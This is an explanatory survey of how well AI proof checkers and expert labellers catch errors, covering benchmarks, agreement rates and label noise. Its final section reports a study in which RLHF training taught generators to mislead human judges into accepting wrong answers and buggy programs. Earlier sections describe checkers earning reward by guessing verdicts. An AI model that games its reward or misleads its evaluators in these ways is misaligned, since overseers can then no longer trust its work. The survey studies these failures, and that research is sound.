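A single mark can show whether a checker's verdict is right, but not whether its reasons are. To test the reasons, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts write down what was wrong with each proof in *AdvancedMathBench*. The test contains 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, and people with PhD-level training in mathematics read each proof.

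Kong's experts kept reading past the first mistake, where PRM800K's labellers had stopped, because the first mistake in a model's proof is often trivial and the serious one comes later. They recorded the first fatal error, which breaks the whole argument, and any recoverable errors before it, which a small correction would fix.

In one example, the task is to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The proof uses calculus to show that a shortest curve, if one exists, must be a circle. Its fatal error is to then conclude that the circle is the shortest without proving that a shortest curve exists. Four steps earlier, the proof also mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. A checker that rejected the proof only because of the signs would give the right verdict but miss the fatal error.

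Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each checker's critique with the experts' notes. This is much easier than judging the proof itself, and its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. It gave credit as follows:

- **1:** a correct acceptance, or a rejection that finds all the relevant errors
- **0.75:** a rejection that finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a minor false alarm
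- **0.5:** a rejection of an invalid proof for mostly the wrong reasons
- **0:** the wrong verdict

For proofs with only recoverable errors, the two middle grades depend on how well the critique matches those errors. The table compares this scoring with scoring by verdict alone. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on valid and invalid proofs, so a checker can't score well by accepting every proof.

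| Checker | Valid proofs, verdict only | Invalid proofs, verdict only | Invalid proofs, with reasons | Overall, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score of the models tested, at 65.1. It scored 55.8 on invalid proofs, but rejecting a proof for the wrong reasons earned half credit, so this doesn't mean that it correctly explained the faults in 55.8% of them. Across all the models, scoring by verdict alone overstated performance by 9.0 points overall and by 12.3 points on invalid proofs. These gaps would be wider if rejections for the wrong reasons earned no credit.

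These figures describe difficult cases. Kong and colleagues had chosen proofs on which another checker gave inconsistent verdicts when they ran it several times.

Other work also finds correct verdicts reached for poor reasons. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak model judged other models' answers, and reviewers read its explanations. They called 30% to 75% of its correct rejections lucky, depending on the debate format, because the model had not done the work needed to justify them. Naik and colleagues' datasets gave only marks, so they had GPT-5 mini annotate the errors in 140 flawed proofs. When two small models used a set of prompts designed to expose errors, about 15% of the errors they reported did not match the annotations.

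GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs in Kong's test. Kong and colleagues concluded that it had been too strict in 94 of these cases, for example by treating a conventional omission as a real gap. But experts can be too lenient. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports a manual review of proofs, from a different set, that experts had accepted and a checker had rejected. When the checker was GPT-5 mini or a stronger model, it had usually found a critical error that the experts had missed.

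### Training on verdicts and training on reasons

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a checker only for its verdict. Most of the roughly 21,000 training labels came from three models that had to agree on each proof, and people audited samples. Two human annotators labelled each of the 238 test proofs, of which 141 were correct and 97 flawed. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, gave the right verdict 82.4% of the time, up from 72.5% before training. On ProofBench, an outside set of expert-marked proofs, it was right 69.4% of the time.

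The team also sorted the flawed proofs into three types and reported how often the 8-billion-parameter version recognised each as flawed:

| Type of error | Share of flawed proofs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumptions | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Invented results | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

Invented results include theorems that the generator calls well known but that may not exist. Averaged over the three types, the trained checker caught about 57% of the flawed proofs, up from 44% before training. Its accuracy on all 238 proofs was 76.8%, which implies that it accepted about 90% of the correct ones, as it had before. It still passed more than two in five flawed proofs, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

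Rewarding only the verdict also made training unstable. Since there are only two possible verdicts, even a model that guesses earns a reward half the time, whatever else it writes. In one case, the checker kept switching between "True" and "False", vaguely criticised the proof as messy, and then correctly rejected it. Rewarding such responses made them more common, and the checker's performance often collapsed within 5 to 10 training steps.

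Yang and colleagues added a second model that withheld the reward from responses with repetition, loops or abrupt conclusions. That model did not assess the mathematics, so a fluent critique that rejects a flawed proof for an invented reason would still earn the full reward.

Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward when they trained their own checker. When rewarded for the verdict alone, it rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and scored 66.4 overall. When the reward also depended on how well its reasons matched the experts' notes, it rejected 72.1% and scored 69.0. Both versions were tested on their verdicts alone, so the better reasons seem to have led to slightly better verdicts. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the gap amounts to just a few of them.

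Shao and colleagues, by contrast, saw no change in score accuracy when they began rewarding good critiques. The results may differ because the critiques were graded differently. Kong's grader had the experts' notes and deducted credit for errors the checker missed, while Shao's grader penalised only errors the checker had invented.

The choice of training proofs mattered more than the choice of reward. Kong and colleagues first added expert marks on more of the hardest proofs. Because most of these proofs were wrong, the checker became too strict, rejecting 79.8% of invalid proofs but accepting only 56.8% of valid ones. They then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' suggestions. This supplied about 1,200 correct examples, and acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%. Finally, they required eight readings of a proof to agree before accepting it, which brought the overall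 score to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 on the same proofs. These scores also count only verdicts, a measure that their larger test had shown to be too generous.

### Matching an examiner's marks

Olympiad examiners give marks from 0 to 7, so they must judge how serious a flaw is as well as find it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On this scale, a gap of four marks counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

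Two human experts had an agreement score of 0.76 with each other. All 14 models in the main comparison scored below 0.70 against the human marks, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53. The 48 solutions cover only six problems, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the experts' 0.76 and the best unaided model's 0.53 is substantial. The human marks are themselves an imprecise standard, since the two experts gave the same mark on only 58% of the solutions, though they were within one mark of each other on 85%.

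## How often do experts misjudge hard reasoning?

Proofs have no answer key, so researchers usually estimate how reliable expert labels are by having two experts mark the same work. Dekoninck and colleagues did this for the Open Proof Corpus, which contains 5,062 model-written proofs for 1,010 competition problems. Their 13 judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level. The rest came from undergraduate contests, and only judges qualified at that level marked them.

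Each judge saw the problem, the proof without the name of the model that wrote it, and an official solution if one existed. The judge then marked the proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification. Judges flagged their verdict as uncertain for fewer than 3% of the proofs. In an earlier trial, four of the judges marked about 300 proofs, and the team used their feedback to clarify the instructions, such as how much a correct proof may leave out.

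Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

Flaws are easy to overlook partly because models seldom flag them. Of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs, only 114 included a statement that the model had failed to solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. An official solution is of limited help because it gives one way to prove the result and doesn't show where a different proof fails. When Dekoninck's team gave the official solutions to models acting as checkers, GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 89%.

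### What an agreement rate can and can't show

Dekoninck and colleagues used the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Let p be the chance that a judge gives the wrong verdict. Two judges agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p². So

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This simplifies to 2p(1 − p) = 0.096, and the solution below one half is p ≈ 0.05. A judge would then misjudge one proof in 20. Because only about 500 proofs were double-marked, that estimate has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 percentage points either way.

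The calculation requires the judges' errors to be independent, meaning that one judge's mistake on a proof makes the other's no more likely. But some flaws are hard for everyone to see. Suppose every judge misses the flaw in the same 10% of proofs, and errs independently 5% of the time on the other 90%. Two judges always agree on the first group. On the rest they agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Then

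agreement rate = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.905 ≈ 91%

error rate of each judge = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

The agreement rate is almost the same as in the corpus, but each judge's error rate is nearly three times the 5% estimate. Shared mistakes count as agreement, so no agreement rate can reveal them.

An agreement rate sets a minimum for the error rate. If two judges give opposite verdicts on a proof that is either correct or flawed, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, or 4.8% here. The 5% estimate is close to this minimum.

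The judges could have missed the same flaws because they had similar training, worked from the same official solutions and, after the first few hundred proofs, also saw lists of possible problems written by o4-mini. Results from AI models show how strong shared errors can be. As a checker, o3 gave the right verdict on 76.9% of its own proofs and on 85% to 88% of proofs by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly, so they weren't simply harder to judge. A model that makes a mistake when writing a proof will probably miss it when checking the proof.

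The 5% figure also averages over two kinds of mistake, accepting a flawed proof and rejecting a correct one. Overlooking a flaw leads only to the first. Judges passed 43% of the proofs in the corpus. If all their mistakes were false acceptances, and independent, the same method implies that a judge would miss the flaw in about 8% of flawed proofs, and about one in eight of the proofs labelled correct would be flawed. For anyone training a checker on those proofs, this is much more worrying than the 5% figure, although both come from the same 90.4%.

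Dekoninck and colleagues also list the 90.4% as the human score in a table of checkers, next to GPT-5's 89.3% for a single verdict and 90.8% for a majority of five. The human figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, but so do the models' scores, which are rates of agreement with human labels. The comparison is therefore fairer than it looks, but it can't show whether people or models are right 90% of the time. If the judges all missed certain flaws, a checker that noticed them would score lower.

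### Agreement on the verdict but not on the error

Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, compared experts' verdicts and also where they found errors. The team had built a checker to grade models' solutions to university textbook exercises, and tested it by having experts mark 600 of the solutions. The experts, who held PhDs in mathematics or had comparable research experience, saw a reference solution but not the checker's verdict. One expert marked all 600 solutions and a second marked 180 of them.

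The two experts agreed on 89.4% of the 180, almost the same rate as in the Open Proof Corpus. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77. The checker agreed with the experts' final verdicts 85.9% of the time.

When both experts rejected a solution, they picked the same step as its first error only 52.8% of the time. Their choices were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time and at least two steps apart in the remaining 23.1%. Some of those differences may be about where the same mistake begins. In other cases, the expert who chose the later step had presumably missed the earlier mistake or thought it harmless, and rejected the solution only because of another one. If so, experts miss more errors than their disagreements over whether to reject a solution suggest, and they are more likely to accept a flawed solution if it has only one error.

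Experts could also label a solution "unjudgeable" if ambiguity or a defect in the problem, the reference solution or the response prevented a reliable verdict. A third expert then reviewed it, along with every disagreement and every low-confidence verdict. According to the published shares, about 1% of solutions were neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they remained unjudgeable. Without this label, experts would have to guess when a problem was badly stated, and the data would not distinguish those guesses from other verdicts.

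These figures deserve some caution. The results table's caption describes how the numbers "should be reported", as if the table were a template. The table also lists 42.3% as the share of solutions, pooled across all models, that passed all eight of the checker's readings, but only one of the five models in the paper's main comparison scored that high. The agreement rate is plausible because it resembles the one in the Open Proof Corpus, but it adds little independent evidence.

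### What careful labels cost

More time and more readers should reduce the number of overlooked errors. The dataset in *Hard2Verify*, released in October 2025, gives an idea of the work involved. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent contest problems. The project employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They labelled all 1,860 steps, and three rounds of review followed to resolve disagreements. Annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

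Annotators followed a strict standard, marking a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was sound. If a step cited a theorem, they had to confirm that the theorem's conditions held. If a solution claimed that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to check that the argument carried over.

In *Hard2Verify*, a solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. Grading and review together averaged about 16 minutes per step, whereas PRM800K's labellers were supposed to need no more than about 30 seconds to confirm a step. At the *Hard2Verify* rate, labelling the whole Open Proof Corpus would take almost 13,000 hours.

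The labels exposed a weakness in many of the 29 checkers tested, all models from 2025 or earlier. The table shows six of them.

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |

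The weaker checkers accepted nearly everything. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro based a general claim about polynomials on an equality it had shown at only one point. The human annotators objected that equality at one point doesn't make two polynomials identical. Seed-OSS-36B, a checker from ByteDance, passed the step without mentioning the problem.

Longer reasoning helped the checkers more than majority voting did. When gpt-oss-20B reasoned only briefly, a majority vote over up to 16 verdicts was hardly better than a single verdict. Letting it reason at length raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 on a measure that combines the two columns in the table. A majority vote removes only mistakes that vary between verdicts, so the model must have repeated most of its mistakes when it reasoned briefly. Adding human readers also fails to remove shared mistakes if they are all in a hurry or all lack the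 same piece of knowledge.

Reviewers may also rely on the judgement of whoever read the work before them. In *Hard2Verify*, the review rounds checked existing annotations, and a reviewer who starts from a colleague's verdict may be inclined to accept it. Mathematicians do something similar with published proofs. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* reports interviews with nine research mathematicians and identifies three reading strategies: going through the proof line by line, reading it in modules, and relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have already read it. The third strategy saves a lot of time, but it means that a proof approved by ten readers may have been checked by far fewer.

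### Errors that experts overlook

Experts can give a wrong label because they overlook an error, run short of time or lack specialist knowledge. They can also disagree because they apply different standards, in which case neither label is necessarily wrong. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, though each needs a different remedy.

Overlooked errors are the easiest to measure, because researchers can plant errors in a text and count how many readers find. The best-known experiments tested referees for medical journals. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) recruited 607 BMJ reviewers and sent them three papers, one after another, each containing nine major errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the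 third. Training some of them between papers had only a small effect.

At that rate, a referee misses a given major error about 71% of the time. Two referees working independently would both miss it about half the time (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50), and a study of how often referees agree would count those cases as agreement.

In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a manuscript about a fictitious drug trial that contained ten major errors. About 200 replied. Reviewers who recommended publication found 17% of the major errors, and those who recommended rejection found 39%. Just over two-thirds of all the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the manuscript's conclusions.

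These rates don't carry over directly to labelling, because refereeing is a different task. Most referees are unpaid, and their main task is to advise an editor rather than to list every mistake. A referee who has found two reasons to reject a paper may not bother to write down a third, so referees may have noticed some of the errors they left out of their reports. But this explanation doesn't apply to the reviewers who recommended publication, and they found the fewest errors.

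Telling people to look for errors may not change how they read. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, recorded the eye movements of experts and novices as each read one proof to understand it and another to judge whether it was valid. They found negligible differences between the two tasks. Eye movements don't reveal what a reader is thinking, but the result doesn't support the idea that experts read in a different, more careful way when judging a proof.

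In *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians as they judged arguments and found that they used informal reasoning and examples as well as formal logic. Trying an example can quickly expose a false claim, but it can't confirm a general one.

Experts overlook errors even in their own solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) presents 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists who had already solved them. Most contributors adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers, so they knew the subject well. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with internet access and software tools, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50.

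The team had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. After consulting the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer. Haste or lack of knowledge seems unlikely to explain such mistakes.

This way of finding errors can miss mistakes that a physicist and a model share. The physicists re-examined their solutions because a model had given a different answer, so if it had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look again. Matching answers are still good evidence here, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, but they can't rule out a mistake that is easy for both to make.

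### Too little time or too little knowledge

Specialist knowledge makes a large difference in the sciences. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. Other experts, who had or were working towards PhDs in the same field, answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing would give 25%, as each question has four options.

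Half an hour and a search engine were therefore a poor substitute for training in the field. This matters for labelling because expertise is limited to a field. A physicist who marks a solution in organic chemistry is closer to the non-experts than to the experts, so a developer who recruits people with any science PhD may end up with many labels from people working outside their field.

The experts' accuracy on GPQA rises from 65% to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. About a quarter of their wrong answers were therefore slips, which more care might have prevented. The others could reflect gaps in knowledge or faults in the questions. GPQA tested whether experts could answer questions. Judging someone else's reasoning may be easier, but a judge who would have chosen the wrong answer would struggle to notice that a solution reaching the same answer is wrong.

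Time limits seem to have caused some of the mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions contributed by experts in many subjects. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. FutureHouse said one cause was the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

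Few questions at the edge of a research field can be checked in five minutes, so this rule let through writers' mistakes on the hardest questions. The exam's organisers later did their own review and estimated that closer to 18% of the questions in these subjects were faulty. Even the lower figure is high for a test meant to rank models that answer a substantial share of its questions correctly. The gap between the two audits also shows how hard it is to determine whether an expert's answer is wrong.

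The time experts spend checking an answer varies widely between projects. Experts spent two and a half hours on each solution in *Hard2Verify*, while *Humanity's Last Exam* allowed reviewers to stop after five minutes. The resulting labels look the same in a dataset, so anyone who uses expert labels needs to know how long the experts had.

### When experts hold different standards

Experts can reach opposite verdicts because one of them overlooked an error or because they apply different standards. When someone points out the problem, a judge who overlooked it will usually concede, as the physicists in TheoPhysEval did, but a judge with a different standard will say that it doesn't matter.

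Mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether even a short proof is valid. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, found such disagreement when they tracked the eye movements of research mathematicians and beginning undergraduates judging short arguments. The mathematicians attended more to how one line followed from another, while the students spent proportionately more time on surface features.

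In a larger study, *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians a single argument from undergraduate calculus. The argument finds the integral of 1/x by applying the general rule for integrating xᵏ and letting k approach −1. The rule doesn't apply when k is exactly −1, so the argument depends on taking the limit and integrating in either order, a step it doesn't justify. The conclusion is true and the gap can be filled.

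Only 27% of the mathematicians called the argument a valid proof, so two of them chosen at random would agree only about 61% of the time (0.27² + 0.73²). Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Even if they had overlooked the gap at first, they didn't think it mattered once they saw it.

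The formula for turning agreement into an error rate doesn't work in a case like this, because it assumes that each proof has one right verdict. Applied to an agreement rate of 61%, it would give each mathematician an error rate of 27%, which amounts to treating the majority's verdict as right and everyone else's as mistaken.

Instructions can reduce differences in standards, but they don't prevent overlooked errors. The Open Proof Corpus told judges which omissions to tolerate, which may be why so few of its disagreements came from differing standards. But the people who write the instructions choose the standard, and a checker trained on the labels learns it along with the mathematics. *Hard2Verify* chose a stricter standard, so it could fail a proof that the Open Proof Corpus would pass despite a skipped routine argument, without either group of experts having made a mistake.

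Standards can also differ because a question is vague. After the final runs of TheoPhysEval, the team found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. They changed the marking to accept the conventions the models had chosen. This is easy to fix when the answer is a number, but a judge reading a long argument may never realise that its author understood the question differently.

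Medicine leaves more room for such differences. For *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 262 physicians to write criteria for judging chatbots' answers to health questions. When two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, they agreed roughly 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the kind of criterion. Some criteria concern facts, but others concern whether the chatbot expresses the right amount of uncertainty or asks for enough information before answering, and competent doctors can disagree about how much is right.

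### Judging which research is worth doing

Experts agree even less about which research to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, three for each of 45 prompts about open research questions. Four researchers scored each set of three. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

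Baig and colleagues checked whether a preference reflected more than one person's taste by comparing it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined the discussion.

| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The initial 53% agreement is about what chance would produce, and discussion did not raise agreement overall. Only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion clearly beat chance, and that result rests on 65 comparisons. Discussion seems mainly to have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded.

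Lack of time probably contributed. The schedule allowed 90 minutes for reading and scoring 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and the discussion added about four more. But when Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause, haste could explain only part of them:

| Cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
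| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| One of them misread the proposal | 17% |
| One of them did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

More time would help with misreading, and a specialist would be less likely to miss earlier work. Together those two causes account for about a quarter of the disagreements. Clearer writing and prompts might remove another tenth. Disagreements caused by different expectations are harder to resolve, because one researcher may well be right about how a technique will generalise, but nobody can tell which one until someone runs the experiment. Disagreements caused by different priorities would remain even after the experiment.

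Baig and colleagues needed firmer labels than this to test models, so they kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The final set has 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels.

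The selection makes the labels more reliable by leaving out close calls, so the 77% is how often researchers agree when one of them sees a large difference in quality. On a typical pair of proposals for the same prompt, they hardly agreed more often than chance, and one researcher's label would mostly reflect that person's opinion.

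## What do wrong labels do to the checker and to the models it trains?

How much wrong labels harm a checker depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose judges mislabel 5% of proofs at random, because they are tired or skip a line, and a checker gets a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matches the label. On a flawed proof, rejecting gets an average reward of 0.95 and accepting gets 0.05. With perfect labels, the rewards would be 1 and 0. The random errors narrow the gap between the two rewards, so training needs more examples, but it still pushes the checker towards the right verdict.

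Suppose every judge overlooks the same kind of flaw, such as a case that the proof never considers. The judges label each proof with that flaw "correct", so a checker earns 0 for noticing the flaw and 1 for missing it. More labels from the same judges don't help, because they reinforce the same error.

### How wrong labels distort a test score

Researchers also use expert labels to test checkers, and errors in those labels change the scores. Let q be the checker's true accuracy and p the share of labels that are wrong. A verdict matches its label if both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent,

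measured accuracy = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

An estimated 5% of the labels in the Open Proof Corpus are wrong, so a perfect checker would score only 95% on it. GPT-5 scored 89.3%, which implies a true accuracy of (0.893 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 94%. The test set has only 292 proofs, so with sampling error the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 90% to 98%.

The same arithmetic gives the share of disagreements between checker and label in which the label is the one at fault:

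| True accuracy of the checker | Measured accuracy | Disagreements in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72.5% | 14% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

A 5% label error rate matters little for a weak checker, but when a checker is already right 99% of the time, most of the corrections it gets from the labels are mistakes.

Shared errors can even make a worse checker score higher than a better one. In the previous section's example, every judge misses the flaw in the same 10% of proofs and errs at random on 5% of the rest. A perfect checker matches none of the labels in the first group and 95% of the others, for a score of 85.5%. A checker that misses the same flaws as the judges but makes no other errors scores 95.5%, and nothing in the test results would reveal that it is the worse of the two.

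The 94% estimate for GPT-5 therefore depends on the assumption that its errors are independent of the judges' errors. If GPT-5 tends to miss the same flaws as the judges, its true accuracy is lower.

### A small checker trained on the corpus

Dekoninck and colleagues used 1,733 of the corpus's labelled proofs to train a checker with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it for matching the human verdict. Its accuracy on the 292 test proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. With a majority vote over five verdicts, it reached 88.1%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. So training on labels that contain some errors can still make a weak checker much more accurate.

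It is less clear how much of this carries over to other mathematics. The test proofs came from the same mix of competitions and generators as the training proofs. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest that the checker had hardly seen in training, it scored 75.0%, against 72.1% for the untrained version. That difference is smaller than the margin of error on either score, though Dekoninck and colleagues call it a notable improvement. The trained checker scored almost nine points lower on these proofs than on the original test, while the untrained one did about as well on both, so much of what the checker learned seems to have been specific to the kind of proof it trained on.

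Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, judged the corpus's labels too noisy for training or testing the strongest models. (This Mahdavi, at NVIDIA, is not the one whose team read solutions to shortlisted Olympiad problems.) On the test set, gpt-oss-120b scored 87.7%. They took the corpus's 90.4% agreement rate as the accuracy of a human labeller and concluded that the set left too little room for improvement on that score.

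The 90.4% agreement between judges is a fair baseline, because a model as accurate as a single judge should match the labels about that often. A perfect checker would match them more often, because it would disagree with a label only when the label is wrong, whereas two judges can disagree because either one is wrong. If errors are independent, a perfect checker would match 95% of the labels, so gpt-oss-120b could improve by about seven points rather than three.

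They used the labels only to train a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. This caution still makes sense, because much of a strong model's training would be on wrong corrections.

### Learning the wrong lesson from right labels

A checker can learn something false even when every label is right. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this with two deliberately crude checkers, which they ran on the corpus's test set. One was a small classifier that did no reasoning about the proof. It used only a numerical summary of the problem and proof, produced by a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and was right 75.34% of the time, about five percentage points better than Claude Sonnet 4.

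The other was a rule that anyone could apply without reading the proof:

1. If the problem contains the word "triangle", reject the proof.
2. Otherwise, if the text contains a separator made of three hyphens, accept it.
3. Otherwise, reject it.

This rule scored 65.07%, ahead of GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tended to separate sections with hyphens.

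The rule's score is less impressive than it sounds, because by Dekoninck's count only 36% of the test proofs are correct, so a checker that rejected every proof would score 64%. The small classifier is stronger evidence, since it beat that baseline by 11 points. Mahdavi and colleagues list a baseline of 53.2% without explaining it, so the two teams may have counted differently. Training on such data rewards a checker for recognising who wrote a proof and what it is about, both of which are much easier to learn than whether the proof is valid.

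Mahdavi and colleagues tested their own checker, Qwen3-30B, on two other sets to find out what it had learned from training. One set had 204 proofs from 2025 contests, with more reliable labels. The other had solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions ended in the right answer and half in a wrong one, so the checker could not rely on a model's style or a problem's topic. They looked mainly at precision, the share of accepted work that is correct. The table gives results for the majority of five verdicts.

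| Checker | Precision on proofs | Correct proofs accepted | Precision on final answers | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, default instructions | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained, default instructions | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Untrained, stricter instructions | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Training more than doubled the checker's precision on proofs. On final answers, precision rose by only two points, which is within the variation between runs, so a solution that the checker accepted was hardly more likely to be right than before. The checker became much stricter with right and wrong answers alike. Before training, it accepted 67% of the solutions with right answers and, by implication, about 44% of those with wrong ones. Afterwards, it accepted 17% and about 10%.

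Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the checker learned to spot faults of style, such as missing justifications, and to set a better threshold for acceptance, without getting better at the mathematics. The last row of the table supports this, because telling the untrained model to be strict had much the same effect as training it. They expect improvement at the mathematics to take more training on harder proofs.

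Part of the fall in accepted answers may be legitimate, because a strict checker should reject a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning. But the share of accepted solutions with wrong answers fell only from about 40% to 37%, and it should have fallen further if the checker had become better at finding mathematical errors.

Strong checkers make consistent mistakes too. The same team had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that gpt-oss-120b wrote for two very hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Its accuracy was about 85%, yet every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five verdicts fixed the problem, so checking again would not catch these mistakes.

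### Training a generator to convince fallible judges

If a checker misses a certain kind of error, a generator trained against it can earn rewards for work that contains that error. Such training usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a checker learns to predict their ratings, and the generator learns to write outputs that the checker scores highly. The developer wants correct work, but the reward depends on the checker's prediction of what a person would approve.

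*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a generator's mistakes harder for people to detect. In one task, the generator answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained it twice, once with a checker based on people's verdicts on such arguments and once with a checker based on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, the generator wrote a program. The team had no large set of human ratings for this task, but a pilot study showed that people judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. The team therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

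People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They were paid more for correct verdicts. The false acceptance rates below cover only the questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

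| Task and reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | All judging errors before | All judging errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on verdicts for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

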